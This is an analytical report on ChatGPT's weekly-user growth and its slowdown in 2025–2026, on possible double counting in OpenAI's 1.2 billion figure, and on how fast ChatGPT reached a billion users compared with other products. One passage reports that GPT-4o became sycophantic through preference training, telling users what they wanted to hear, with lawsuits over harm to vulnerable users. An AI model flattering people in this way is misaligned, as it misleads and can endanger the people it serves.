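| 4 August to 6 October 2025 | 700 to 800 | 6.7% | 6.7% to 9.8% |
| 6 October 2025 to 27 February 2026 | 800 to 900 | 2.5% | 1.2% to 3.7% |
| 27 February to 31 July 2026 | 900 to 1,000 | 2.1% | 1.0% to 2.1% |

The last column allows for the true totals in March 2025, October 2025 and February 2026 each being up to 50 million higher than OpenAI's round numbers. It uses 700 million and one billion as exact totals because ChatGPT was very close to them on the relevant dates.

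The first two ranges overlap, so growth may not have slowed before October 2025. The last two also overlap. But the lowest possible rate before October is well above the highest possible rate afterwards, so rounding can't explain the slowdown.

The Next Web argues that growth is much harder to sustain at a billion users than at a hundred million. Only a small part of ChatGPT's slowdown came from the automatic fall in percentage growth that occurs when a product adds the same number of users each month. If ChatGPT had kept adding 11 million users a week, as it did for most of 2025, it would still have been growing by more than 5% a month at 900 million users. Instead, it gained fewer than 5 million a week.

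The start of the slowdown is hard to date more precisely. Apptopia, which estimates app use, found that the mobile app's daily users had levelled off between mid-September and mid-October, according to Deep News' *ChatGPT Mobile App Sees Slowed Growth in Downloads and Daily Active Users* (2025). But The Information reported in early December that ChatGPT was nearing 900 million weekly users. If that meant 880 million, ChatGPT could have gained up to 80 million in the two months since Altman's October announcement, close to its old pace. It would then have gained only 30 million in the nine weeks to early February, when the total was 910 million.

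### Altman's claim that growth was back above 10% a month

On 6 February 2026, Altman messaged employees about ChatGPT's renewed growth, according to Business Today's *After code red, OpenAI sees 10% ChatGPT growth* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI CEO says ChatGPT back to over 10% monthly growth, CNBC reports* (2026) puts the rate at more than 10% a month.

ChatGPT's weekly users can't have grown 10% a month for long. At that rate, it would have had nearly 1.6 billion by the end of July, when it was only just reaching a billion.

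Altman could still have been right about a single month. If weekly users had dipped to about 827 million over Christmas and then recovered to 910 million, they would have grown by 10% in January but barely exceeded their early December level. *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) cites Similarweb estimates that show a similar dip and recovery in web traffic, with visits to ChatGPT's website falling by 5.6% in December and rebounding in January. Altman may also have meant another measure, such as messages or revenue, since neither news report specifies what was growing.

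### Did Gemini take users from ChatGPT?

Gemini improved quickly in the second half of 2025. In August, Google released an image generator called Nano Banana, which helped the Gemini app briefly replace ChatGPT at the top of the app store. A new model, Gemini 3, followed in November and overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one.

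Sensor Tower estimated that between August and November, ChatGPT's monthly users rose by about 5% to 810 million and Gemini's by about 30% to 346 million, The Information reported. ChatGPT therefore gained about 40 million users and Gemini about 80 million. Over the year to November, ChatGPT grew slightly faster, by 180% against Gemini's 170%, according to TechCrunch's *ChatGPT's user growth has slowed, report finds*. The estimates of ChatGPT's monthly users must be too low, because OpenAI counted more than 800 million users a week in October, but they may still indicate which chatbot was growing faster.

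ChatGPT's falling market share is weaker evidence about the slowdown than it seems. Nolan reports Apptopia estimates that ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later. Its weekly users more than doubled over about the same period, so it lost share because the market grew even faster.

People who use more than one chatbot also lower ChatGPT's share. *ChatGPT’s market share slips below 50% for first time* (2026) reports Sensor Tower's estimates that in May 2026 ChatGPT had 1.1 billion monthly users and a 46.4% share, while Gemini had 662 million and 27.7%. Each pair of figures implies a total of about 2.4 billion users, which is probably the sum of every chatbot's user count. When a ChatGPT user starts using Gemini too, that sum rises by one and ChatGPT's share falls, even though ChatGPT hasn't lost any users. Apptopia estimated that one in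 five users of AI apps used several.

Web traffic in late 2025 is weak evidence that people switched from ChatGPT to Gemini. Visits to ChatGPT's website fell from about 6 billion in October to 5.84 billion in November, while visits to Gemini's rose by 14% to 1.35 billion, according to Similarweb figures in *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025). ChatGPT's loss of about 160 million visits was close to Gemini's gain of about 170 million, but November is a day shorter than October. ChatGPT had about 194 million visits a day in October and 195 million in November, so the monthly fall doesn't show that people left for Gemini. ChatGPT's traffic did fall in December, but many schools and offices were closed then, and both websites' traffic rose in January.

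Gemini more likely slowed ChatGPT's growth by reaching new users first. Google has built Gemini into Android, and TechCrunch reports that about twice as many American Android users use Gemini through the operating system as through the separate app. Some of these users might otherwise have tried ChatGPT.

Google's user totals don't fit this explanation very well, though. Gemini grew from 450 million monthly users in July 2025 to 650 million in October, while ChatGPT was still gaining 11 million users a week. Gemini gained only another 100 million in the following quarter, when ChatGPT's growth slowed too. If Gemini had been taking people who would otherwise have joined ChatGPT, ChatGPT's growth should have slowed most in the summer, unless the effect took several months to appear. Both chatbots slowed at about the same time, which suggests that something else was slowing them both.

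### GPT-5 and stricter safety behaviour

The slowdown began with GPT-5's release in August 2025, according to The Information. Some users complained that the model was a smaller improvement than they had expected and had a colder personality than GPT-4o. OpenAI then brought GPT-4o back, but only for paying subscribers.

Some evidence suggests that a chatbot's personality affects how much people use it. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a *Wall Street Journal* article on how OpenAI trained GPT-4o. OpenAI repeatedly showed users two answers, asked which they preferred and trained the model to produce more answers like the ones they chose. One person who worked on the model said this training caused a "wow" bump in daily users. It also helped make the model sycophantic, meaning it tended to tell people what they wanted to hear. Families of users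 who had killed themselves or become delusional sued OpenAI, accusing it of putting engagement ahead of safety.

OpenAI made GPT-5 less agreeable and tightened other safety measures, which may have reduced use. In November 2025, the journalist Alex Heath reported that OpenAI's CFO, Sarah Friar, had told investors on a private call that time spent on ChatGPT fell slightly after the company introduced content restrictions in early August. *OpenAI CFO acknowledges ChatGPT growth slowdown tied to content restrictions* (TBPN Digest, 2025) summarises his report. OpenAI planned to loosen the restrictions for adults from December.

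Despite the digest's title, Friar's admission was about time spent, not the number of users. Someone who uses ChatGPT for ten minutes a day instead of eleven still counts as a weekly user. The restrictions also took effect at about the same time as GPT-5's release, so it is impossible to tell which reduced use. The fall seems to have been small. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) reports that people who used the app in November spent 17 minutes a day in it, 6% more than in March.

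By October 2025, OpenAI's executives were worried about ChatGPT's usage and had declared a "code orange", saying that it faced intense competition and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Code Red Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT* attributes this to *The New York Times*. They wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year. If weekly users had risen by the same percentage, ChatGPT would have ended 2025 with about 840 million, far short of the target of one billion. The executives had probably given up on that target by October, unless they meant 5% on top of the growth they already expected.

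The main argument against blaming GPT-5 is that ChatGPT kept gaining weekly users at its earlier pace for two months after the release. GPT-5 also can't have started the slowdown in app download growth, which began in April, according to the Apptopia analysis. That slowdown is unsurprising, because the image generator had just caused an exceptional surge.

### The "code red" memo

On 1 December 2025, two weeks after the release of Gemini 3, Altman sent employees a memo declaring a "code red". Red is the highest of the three levels OpenAI uses to rank urgent problems, above orange and yellow, according to Quartz's *Sam Altman sounds a code red warning as ChatGPT's lead narrows*. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," Altman wrote, as quoted in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025).

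Altman wanted ChatGPT to be faster and more reliable, answer a wider range of questions and adapt better to each user. He also told staff to make better use of users' feedback, the kind of training data that had made GPT-4o popular and sycophantic. By then, OpenAI had changed its training to limit the influence of that feedback.

To free up staff, OpenAI delayed its plans for advertising, shopping agents and a personal assistant called Pulse, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman declares a ‘code red’ for ChatGPT as Gemini usage surges*. Altman also called for an eight-week pause on side projects such as Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The advertising delay was short, since OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February.

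OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within two weeks of the memo and a new image generator on 16 December. The memo contributed little to GPT-5.2. Kahn and colleagues report that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters the model had been in development for months, although the extra staff had helped with the launch.

In February 2026, OpenAI's leaders told investors that growth had picked up again because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had a warmer personality and were better at office work, according to The Information. But any recovery was brief, as weekly users grew by about 2.5% a month before the end of February and 2.1% a month afterwards. If GPT-5's coldness had been the main reason growth slowed, the warmer models should have raised it more.

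### Anthropic's Claude

Claude, Anthropic's rival chatbot, was much smaller than Gemini but grew quickly in 2026. Its audience on phones and the web was 452% larger in May than a year earlier, according to *State of AI 2026*, a post on Sensor Tower's blog (Huang, 2026). In the United States, Claude's share of chatbot users rose from 4.4% to almost 14% over the same period.

The best evidence that Claude reduced use of ChatGPT is Sensor Tower's data on American ChatGPT users who installed Claude in the first three months of 2026. A month later, they were using the ChatGPT app 5% less than their average over the previous eight months, according to ICT Business' *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Monthly Users in Record Time* (2026).

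An effect of that size would hardly have changed ChatGPT's growth. Claude's app had 56 million monthly users in the second quarter of 2026. Even if all of them also used ChatGPT and cut their use by 5%, the lost use would equal that of 2.8 million people, or about 0.3% of ChatGPT's weekly users. With web users included, Claude's audience was 245 million, and the loss would be just over 1%.

The effect on the weekly total was probably smaller still, because only people who stopped using ChatGPT completely would lower it, and with an average fall in use of 5%, very few could have done so. The comparison also lacks a control group of similar people who did not install Claude. Some who installed it in early March were angry with OpenAI over the Pentagon agreement and might have used ChatGPT less even without Claude.

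Claude did far more damage to OpenAI's sales to businesses. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic had 40% of the market for business use of AI models, compared with 27% for OpenAI. OpenAI disputed the figures and pointed out that Menlo has invested in Anthropic. But the *Journal* also gave Anthropic's gains as one reason OpenAI missed revenue targets in early 2026.

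These losses barely affected the number of ChatGPT users, because business users make up only about 1% of the weekly total. But business customers accounted for 40% of OpenAI's revenue by the summer, Friar said, according to PYMNTS. A loss that OpenAI would notice immediately in its revenue might therefore not show up in a user count rounded to the nearest 100 million.

### The Pentagon agreement

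On 28 February 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement with the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. Anthropic had just refused to work with the department, and many people online called for a boycott of ChatGPT. Some also objected to Greg Brockman's $25 million donation to a political group supporting President Trump, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

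American users uninstalled the ChatGPT app 295% more often that day than the day before. One-star reviews rose by 775%, and Claude reached first place in Apple's US app store. These figures come from another post on Sensor Tower's blog, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026).

The number of people using ChatGPT changed much less. In the United States, the app's daily users fell 13% on the Saturday of the announcement and another 5% on Sunday. Part of this was probably the usual weekend lull, because daily users were only 2% lower than in the previous week. Even if 2% of the roughly 100 million Americans who used ChatGPT each week had left for good, ChatGPT would have lost only 2 million of its more than 900 million users. Worldwide, daily users rose 3% on Monday.

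The reaction lasted longer than a weekend. Huang reports that US uninstalls of ChatGPT peaked in the week of 9 to 15 March, at about three times the app's average. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March. ChatGPT then regained the lead and kept it at least until Sensor Tower's report in June. The gap in downloads remained much narrower than before, so the lasting effect may have been on which chatbot new users chose. Claude's rise may also have had other causes, such as better models.

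The organisers of the QuitGPT boycott said more than 1.5 million people had taken part. According to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT*, the campaign counted people who had cancelled a subscription, shared a boycott message or registered on its website. Even if all of them had stopped using ChatGPT, they would have made up less than 0.2% of its weekly users.

OpenAI's totals also suggest that the Pentagon agreement did not have a large effect. If ChatGPT had kept growing by 2.5% a month after February, it would have had about 1.02 billion weekly users at the end of July, instead of one billion. On these rounded figures, everything that became worse after February reduced the total by only about 20 million users, and the agreement can have caused only part of that.

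### Subscriber churn

Bloomberg (2026) reported that *The Wall Street Journal* had linked OpenAI's trouble keeping subscribers to Gemini's growing popularity, but the published summaries of the *Journal*'s article give no churn rate. *OpenAI’s ‘flatlining’ subs in Europe* (Edwards, 2025) provides other evidence of a problem. It cites Deutsche Bank data showing that spending on ChatGPT subscriptions had been flat for four months in the largest European markets. Edwards was writing in mid-October, so the plateau began around June, before GPT-5's release. Flat spending could mean that few people were subscribing or that cancellations were offsetting many new subscriptions.

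OpenAI gave a more positive account in February 2026, saying that January and February were on course to be its best months ever for new subscribers (Malik, 2026, *ChatGPT reaches 900M weekly active users*). Churn could still have been high, because a company can gain many subscribers in a month and lose almost as many.

The total number of subscribers is more informative because it reflects both new subscriptions and cancellations. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had 35 million individual subscribers in July 2025 and 50 million in February 2026. That total grew 43%, compared with 29% for weekly users, so cancellations weren't outpacing new subscriptions. The Information still put the number at "over 50 million" in late July 2026. Growth may have stalled by then, or the reporters may have been using the February figure.

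Whatever the churn rate, cancellations would have had little effect on the number of weekly users, because people who cancel can keep using the free plan. If a tenth of the 50 million subscribers had cancelled and stopped using ChatGPT entirely, the weekly total would have fallen by about half a percent.

### Was ChatGPT running out of people to reach?

Sensor Tower suggested that ChatGPT's slow growth in late 2025 could mean its market was nearly saturated. This is plausible in rich countries, where 30% of internet users were already using ChatGPT every week by mid-2025. In US polls reported by Epoch AI, the share of registered voters who used AI tools at least once or twice a week rose only from 36.5% in early summer to 38.9% in November. The question covered all AI tools, so people switching from ChatGPT to Gemini can't explain the small rise.

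Growth continued elsewhere, including in India, where Epoch AI reports that ChatGPT's daily users increased sevenfold in a year. Epoch AI also reports that India had more than twice as many ChatGPT users as the United States, which conflicts with other reports that India was the second-largest market. The difference may come from counting daily instead of weekly users. But Asia also showed signs of slowing in early 2026, when AI app downloads there fell for the first time, by 3.3%, because of declines in China and India.

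A simple model makes it possible to test whether ChatGPT was approaching a fixed limit. In logistic growth, the growth rate falls as a product fills its market:

g = r × (1 − N/K)

Here, g is the monthly growth rate, N is the number of users, K is the maximum number of users the product can reach, and r is the monthly growth rate when it has almost no users. ChatGPT grew by 8.5% a month when it had about 600 million users, on average, and by 2.5% when it had about 850 million. Those two points give a K of about 950 million and an r of 23%.

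Both results are wrong. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by the end of September 2026. The model also implies that ChatGPT should have grown by 19% a month when it had 150 million users, but according to OpenAI's totals, it grew by about 7% a month between November 2023 and August 2024. A single worldwide limit therefore can't explain the slowdown, although some countries may have been close to their own limits.

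ChatGPT still had many people left to reach. About 6 billion people use the internet. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, where more than a billion of them live, or in Russia or Iran. Of the remaining 4.7 billion or so, about one in five used ChatGPT each week in February 2026. If 30% had, as in rich countries, it would have had about 1.4 billion weekly users. The closed markets limit how many users ChatGPT can have, but they can't have caused the slowdown, because they were already closed when it was growing by 8.5% a month.

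### Which causes have the best evidence?

The causes rank differently for users and for revenue:

| Rank | Slower growth in weekly users | Weaker revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini: moderate evidence | Claude's gains among businesses: strong evidence |
| 2 | GPT-5 and stricter safety behaviour: moderate | Subscriber churn: moderate |
| 3 | Saturation: moderate in rich countries, weak worldwide | Gemini's effect on subscriptions: weak |
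| 4 | The Pentagon agreement: weak | The Pentagon agreement: weak |
| 5 | Claude: weak | – |
| 6 | Subscriber churn: very weak | – |

Competition from Gemini is only a slightly better explanation for the slower user growth than disappointment with GPT-5. Outside estimates and OpenAI's decisions support the Gemini explanation, while the evidence for GPT-5's role relies more on leaks and the timing of its release. The two causes may also have reinforced each other, since a disappointing model gave people a reason to try a rival just as Google was releasing better models.

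The growth that followed is hard to reconcile with any of the top three explanations for the slowdown. ChatGPT gained about 200 million weekly users in August and September 2026, even though Gemini was still growing that summer and rich countries had at least as many ChatGPT users as before. Either these obstacles were weaker than they had seemed, or something OpenAI has not explained overcame them.

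## How many distinct people are behind the figure?

Probably fewer than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, because OpenAI's method can count one person several times. The evidence fits about 0.9 to 1.2 billion people, but that range is a judgement, because OpenAI hasn't published the separate totals for signed-in and logged-out users needed for a proper calculation.

### How one person becomes several users

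The best description of the method is in a footnote to the 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues, who counted logins and browser cookies. According to Radar Digital, they acknowledged that this count can exceed the number of distinct people.

If a woman signs in to ChatGPT with a personal email address on her phone and another address at work, OpenAI counts her as two users. If she also looks something up on her partner's tablet without signing in, OpenAI counts a third user from the tablet's cookie. Using one account on both a phone and a laptop doesn't add a user, because the login is the same.

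Clearing cookies would inflate a monthly total made by OpenAI's method more than it inflates the weekly total. Someone who visits once a week without signing in, and clears their cookies each time, counts as one user in any given week but would count as four or five over a month.

Other companies identify users in much the same way. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot conversations change over time, uses data from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, where users are also identified by a combination of logins and cookies. To identify users in a second dataset, WildChat, the researchers had only scrambled internet addresses, which they considered far less reliable.

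Several people can also look like one when they share an internet address. The researchers removed 3,099 WildChat addresses that seemed to belong to shared networks, such as those linked to more than three countries. These addresses accounted for 677,000 conversations, an average of more than 200 each.

Sharing lowers OpenAI's count too. A couple with one login count as one user, as do pupils who take turns at a classroom computer without signing in. The effect is probably small, because people have little reason to share a free account. Paid accounts are more tempting to share, and ChatGPT had just over 100 million paying users in December 2026. If one in five of them shared an account with someone who had no other access, OpenAI would miss about 20 million people, or less than 2% of the total.

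### When logged-out users entered the total

OpenAI's early totals can't include logged-out users, because everyone had to sign in until 1 April 2024. The totals almost certainly included logged-out users by August 2025. The study distinguishes signed-in users from all active users, and Radar Digital reports that it put all active users at more than 700 million at the end of July 2025. Nick Turley announced 700 million a few days later. If he had left out logged-out users, his figure should have been lower than the study's, unless there were too few of them to change a rounded number.

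OpenAI may therefore have widened its count at some point in those 16 months, and part of the growth it reported may have come from the change. If 15% of the 700 million were logged out, and OpenAI began counting logged-out users only after announcing 200 million in August 2024, signed-in users would have grown threefold in a year instead of 3.5-fold.

The actual percentage is unknown. The marketing firm Airefs notes that OpenAI has not published a precise split between guests and signed-in users, and that outside analytics firms can't separate the two cleanly. The study's sample covers only messages from signed-in adults, so it can't supply the percentage or show whether logged-out visitors tend to come back under new cookies.

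Double counting affects growth rates less than totals, as long as the counting method stays the same. If 10% of the users in every total are repeats, each total is too high but the growth rate between them is correct. The growth rate is overstated only if repeats make up a larger share of later totals.

### The dispute of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, people on social media again pointed to the footnote and questioned whether 1.2 billion weekly users meant 1.2 billion people. The website FourWeekMBA took up the criticism, and Radar Digital covered it two days later. Radar Digital's article includes no reply from OpenAI.

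The criticism was right about the method, but the double counting had already been reported. Orland (2025) described it in *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?* on 15 September 2025, the day the study became public. He mentioned both logged-out people with several devices and signed-in people with several email addresses, and thought OpenAI's figures might be "slightly off" as a result.

The difference matters more now because OpenAI uses the 1.2 billion figure to attract advertisers, who want to know how many people they can reach. Advertisers can't reach subscribers on the ad-free plans.

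Radar Digital found no proof that OpenAI had deliberately manipulated its numbers, and no reliable public estimate of how many people the numbers represent. It also noted that OpenAI may have changed its method since the study.

### Sensor Tower's estimates

The best outside estimates come from Sensor Tower, which says it tracks 5 million consumers worldwide, according to The Information. Random error is tiny in a panel that large, but the estimates could still be badly wrong if its members use ChatGPT more or less than other people do.

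Sensor Tower has published two figures for monthly users in May 2026, one billion and about 1.1 billion. The lower figure counts mobile app users, as both ICT Business and TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) specify. The higher one is a cross-platform estimate, according to Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*.

Sensor Tower's figures for Claude support this explanation. In the set of figures where ChatGPT has 1.1 billion users, Claude has 245 million, but Claude's app had only 56 million in the second quarter. The larger set must therefore include people who use the chatbots in a web browser.

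If Sensor Tower removed the overlap between app and browser users, only about 100 million people used ChatGPT in a browser and never in the app. That seems low for a website with billions of visits a month, but it is possible if most visitors also have the app on their phones.

An earlier estimate is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's numbers. Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had 810 million monthly users in November 2025. That is barely more than the 800 million weekly users OpenAI had reported a month earlier, and fewer than the roughly 850 million ChatGPT probably had each week by then.

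The 810 million were most likely app users only. The Information doesn't specify this, but the figure fits Sensor Tower's other estimates for the app. TechSpot reports that the app's monthly users grew by 62% in the year to May 2026, which implies about 617 million in May 2025. The number would then have risen by 31% to 810 million in the first six months, and by 23% to one billion in the next six. OpenAI's 850 million would also include people who used only the website, so the two figures would not conflict.

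If the 810 million included website users, at least one of the two companies was wrong. Sensor Tower may have missed some users, or OpenAI may have counted some people twice.

Gemini's figures give a rough idea of how far Sensor Tower's estimates can differ from a company's own count. According to The News in Data, Sensor Tower estimated that Gemini had 662 million monthly users in May 2026, while Google announced 900 million that month. The estimate was 26% lower. If Sensor Tower had underestimated ChatGPT's users by the same proportion, the true monthly total would have been about 1.5 billion. But Google may count some people who use Gemini through other products, so the gap may not be Sensor Tower's error.

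Google estimated that ChatGPT had about 600 million monthly users in March 2025, according to court documents cited in *When Will ChatGPT Hit 1 Billion Weekly Users?*, a post on the software company SentiSight's blog. That is 20% more than the 500 million weekly users OpenAI reported at the end of that month, a plausible gap between a monthly and a weekly count. The post instead pairs Google's estimate with 800 million weekly users, which is impossible because a service can't have fewer users in a month than in a week of that month.

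### What web traffic can show

Visits to ChatGPT's website have grown much more slowly than its reported users. Epoch AI found that traffic rose about 1.5-fold between November 2024 and November 2025, while weekly users roughly tripled. Since then, traffic seems to have stopped growing altogether:

| Month | Website visits | Weekly users | Visits in the month per weekly user |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 3.9 billion | 400 million | 9.8 |
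| August 2025 | 5.8 billion | 700 million | 8.4 |
| April 2026 | 5.5 billion | About 930 million | 5.9 |

The visit counts for 2025 come from the SentiSight post, and the one for April 2026 is a Similarweb estimate cited by the software company Elfsight. The weekly user counts are OpenAI's, except the one for April 2026, which is estimated by assuming steady growth between February and the end of July.

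Epoch AI's explanation is that people moved from the website to the app, which Similarweb's traffic data do not cover. The app had 1.9 billion downloads between October 2024 and September 2025, more than any other app. Downloads can't be converted into a count of people, because someone with a phone and tablet may download the app twice, but they show that the app's audience was growing very quickly.

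Flat web traffic is also weak evidence that duplicate cookies did not produce the 230 million weekly users ChatGPT gained between August 2025 and April 2026. OpenAI identifies logged-out users by browser cookie, so most of the double counting among them should come from the website. Each new cookie requires at least one visit, so enough duplicates to produce that growth would probably have increased web traffic too. But a few hundred million extra visits a month could go unnoticed if regular users were moving to the app.

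High traffic doesn't prove that many people use ChatGPT without signing in. Airefs treats 6.1 billion monthly visits, far more than the number of registered accounts, as a sign of repeat visits, bots and a meaningful amount of guest use. But 900 million signed-in weekly users could produce that many visits by opening the website an average of fewer than seven times a month.

Browsing panels avoid the problem of duplicate cookies. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* uses a panel of households, 9,481 of which visited ChatGPT over ten months, and records both signed-in and anonymous use. The panel counts a household once even if it clears its cookies, but it also counts a family of four ChatGPT users as one, so it can't show how many people use ChatGPT.

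### A check against an American survey

Surveys count people directly, so duplicate accounts and cookies can't inflate their results. In March 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,123 American adults and found that 34% had used ChatGPT, according to SQ Magazine's *OpenAI Statistics*. The United States has about 267 million adults, so 34% is about 91 million people. Sampling error alone could move this estimate by 3 or 4 million in either direction.

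The best available figure for U.S. usage is indirect. India passed 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, and only the United States was a larger market, according to SMEStreet's *OpenAI Signals Report Highlights AI Use Trends In India*. If "larger" refers to users, the United States also had more than 100 million, or at least 11% of the 900 million worldwide.

The two numbers are almost a year apart, and Pew asked whether people had ever used ChatGPT, not whether they had used it that week. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025. If Americans also made up 11% of weekly users then, about 55 million would have been American. That is 60% of Pew's estimate of the number of Americans who had ever used ChatGPT, which is high but believable.

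The American share was probably larger in early 2025, because ChatGPT has since grown faster in poorer countries. If the share was 18%, ChatGPT would have had 90 million weekly users in the United States, almost exactly the number of American adults who had ever used it. Some of those users could be teenagers, but a figure that high would strongly suggest double counting. Without OpenAI's figures by country, the check can't rule out double counting.

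Search Engine Land gives a much lower figure of 67.7 million American users, without specifying a period. This is probably an older number or one based on a narrower definition. If it were the weekly number for early 2026, India would already have overtaken the United States.

The European Union's Digital Services Act also requires OpenAI to publish user numbers for ChatGPT's search feature. These numbers are little help in checking the worldwide total because they cover only one feature in one region. A person in France who uses ChatGPT only to rewrite emails would count towards OpenAI's 1.2 billion but not towards the European figure.

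### How far below 1.2 billion could the number be?

The number of people falls below one billion only if more than one in six of the users OpenAI counts are duplicates, after allowing for shared accounts. Sensor Tower's cross-platform estimate of about 1.1 billion monthly users in May 2026 gives a rough idea of whether that is likely. OpenAI's weekly total was then about 950 million, assuming steady growth between its February and July figures.

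The small gap between them could mean that most people who use ChatGPT in a month also use it in any given week. It could also mean that OpenAI's weekly total contains many repeats. If Sensor Tower's estimate is correct, the number of repeats depends on how many monthly users there really are for each weekly user:

| Monthly users per weekly user | Weekly users in May 2026 | Repeats in OpenAI's count | People behind 1.2 billion, with the same share of repeats |
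|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 950 million | None | 1.2 billion |
| 1.3 | 846 million | 11% | 1.07 billion |
| 1.5 | 733 million | 23% | 0.93 billion |

If ChatGPT has two monthly users for every weekly one, as Mobile Dev Memo suggested, the number of people would be about 700 million. That seems too low, because OpenAI would have to be counting more than 40% of its users twice, and its researchers would be unlikely to have mentioned such a large error only in a footnote.

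The 2025 study offers another rough guide. It estimated that around 10% of the world's adults, or about 570 million people, had adopted ChatGPT when OpenAI was counting 700 million users. The same ratio today would give about 980 million adults, and adding teenagers could bring the total above a billion. However, the 10% may simply be a rounded figure, so the ratio doesn't measure double counting.

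These calculations give the range of 0.9 to 1.2 billion, but they can't show where in that range the number lies. Sensor Tower's low figure for Gemini is a reason to favour the upper half, because if the firm also underestimates ChatGPT's monthly audience, OpenAI's weekly count contains fewer repeats than the table implies. More than a billion people probably use ChatGPT every week, although no one outside OpenAI can confirm it.

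## Was ChatGPT the fastest product to reach a billion users?

ChatGPT reached a billion users in fewer months than Facebook, Instagram or TikTok, but it wasn't the fastest product overall. Meta and Google have added AI features to services that billions of people already used, and some of those features reached a billion users sooner. Relative to the number of people online, ChatGPT spread about as fast as TikTok, and perhaps no faster than Facebook.

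The News in Data counts the months from each product's launch:

| Product | Launch date used | One billion users | Months | Type of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | August 2026 | 44 | Weekly |
| TikTok | September 2017, outside China | Announced 27 September 2021 | 49 | Monthly |
| Instagram | 6 October 2010 | Announced 20 June 2018 | 92 | Monthly |
| Facebook | 4 February 2004, at Harvard only | 14 September 2012 | 103 | Monthly |

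The companies' own announcements support these figures, though Instagram and TikTok probably passed a billion users somewhat before they announced it. Instagram had reported 800 million users in September 2017, according to *With a billion users, Instagram takes on YouTube in video* (Charpentrat, 2018). Even if it had reached a billion that month, it would have taken 83 months. For most of that time it also had a powerful owner in Facebook, which bought it in 2012, when it had just 40 million users, according to *Instagram reaches 1 billion monthly users* (Engadget, 2018).

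### How close was TikTok?

TikTok took only five months longer than ChatGPT to reach a billion users, and the true gap may be smaller. TikTok's *Thanks a billion!* (2021) doesn't say when it reached the milestone, but DW's *TikTok says it has more than 1 billion users* (2021) reports that it did so over the summer. If that was in June, TikTok took 45 months.

TikTok's launch date is also debatable. Statista dates its international launch to 2016, which makes the time just over five years, but that was when its owner, ByteDance, released Douyin, the separate Chinese app. September 2017 is the better starting point for a total that excludes Douyin. However, some of TikTok's growth came from absorbing the users of Musical.ly, another video app, in August 2018.

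ChatGPT's lead is larger if both products' users are counted monthly. Sensor Tower estimates that the app alone reached a billion monthly users in May 2026, less than 42 months after ChatGPT's launch. Across all platforms, ChatGPT probably reached a billion earlier. Sensor Tower's estimate of monthly users on all platforms that May was about 16% higher than OpenAI's weekly total. If the gap was the same at the end of 2025, when ChatGPT had roughly 900 million weekly users, it already had a billion monthly users about 37 months after launch.

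The News in Data found that TikTok was ahead of ChatGPT at the same age for about two and a half years. That lead, too, depends partly on comparing monthly users with weekly ones. TikTok had 508 million monthly users in December 2019, 27 months after its launch, according to Tubefilter's *TikTok Says It's Got 1 Billion Monthly Active Users* (2021). ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users at that age, but Google put its monthly total for the following month at about 600 million. At 34 months, TikTok had 689 million monthly users (in July 2020), while ChatGPT had nearly 800 million weekly users.

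### Did Facebook take six years or eight and a half?

Facebook took more than eight and a half years from its launch to reach a billion users. But the July 2026 AFP report on CTV News gives the time as six years "after launching its social network", and a French version, La Télé's *OpenAI dépasse le milliard d'utilisateurs actifs avec ChatGPT* (2026), gives the same figure.

The end date is clear. Facebook announced on 4 October 2012 that it had reached one billion monthly users, and its fact sheet gave the time as 12:45 p.m. Pacific on 14 September, according to The Next Web (2012). Facebook counted from 2004. In its results for that quarter, a copy of which was posted on TechPowerUp, it mentioned connecting a billion people "since founding the company eight years ago".

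AFP may have counted from Facebook's opening to the general public. Until September 2006, people could register only with an email address from a supported school, company or other organisation. On 26 September, Facebook (2006) let in anyone with a valid email address. The period from then to 14 September 2012 is 12 days short of six years, which closely matches AFP's figure. But neither version of the story mentions the 2006 opening, so AFP may also have simply made a mistake.

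Six years is a reasonable figure for how long Facebook took to reach a billion users once anyone could join, as anyone in a supported country could with ChatGPT from its first day. Facebook's early restrictions also kept it small. It had only 12 million users at the end of 2006, according to a list of past totals by the Associated Press (2012), so about 99% of its first billion users joined after it opened to everyone. If AFP counted from that opening, its only error was describing it as the launch.

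ChatGPT grew much faster than Facebook, whether Facebook's growth is measured from its launch at Harvard or from its opening to the public. Facebook had 50 million users 44 months after the launch, and between 400 and 500 million 44 months after the opening.

### Meta AI and Gemini

Meta AI, the assistant from Facebook's parent company, reached a billion monthly users in 20 months by Meta's count. Meta began releasing a test version in the United States on 27 September 2023 (Meta, 2023). It was available in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram from the first day, according to Axios' *Meta debuts new AI assistant and chatbots* (2023). On 30 April 2025, Meta reported "almost 1 billion monthly actives" (Meta, 2025). Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told shareholders on 28 May that it had reached a billion, according to NBC DFW's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta AI has 1 billion monthly active users*.

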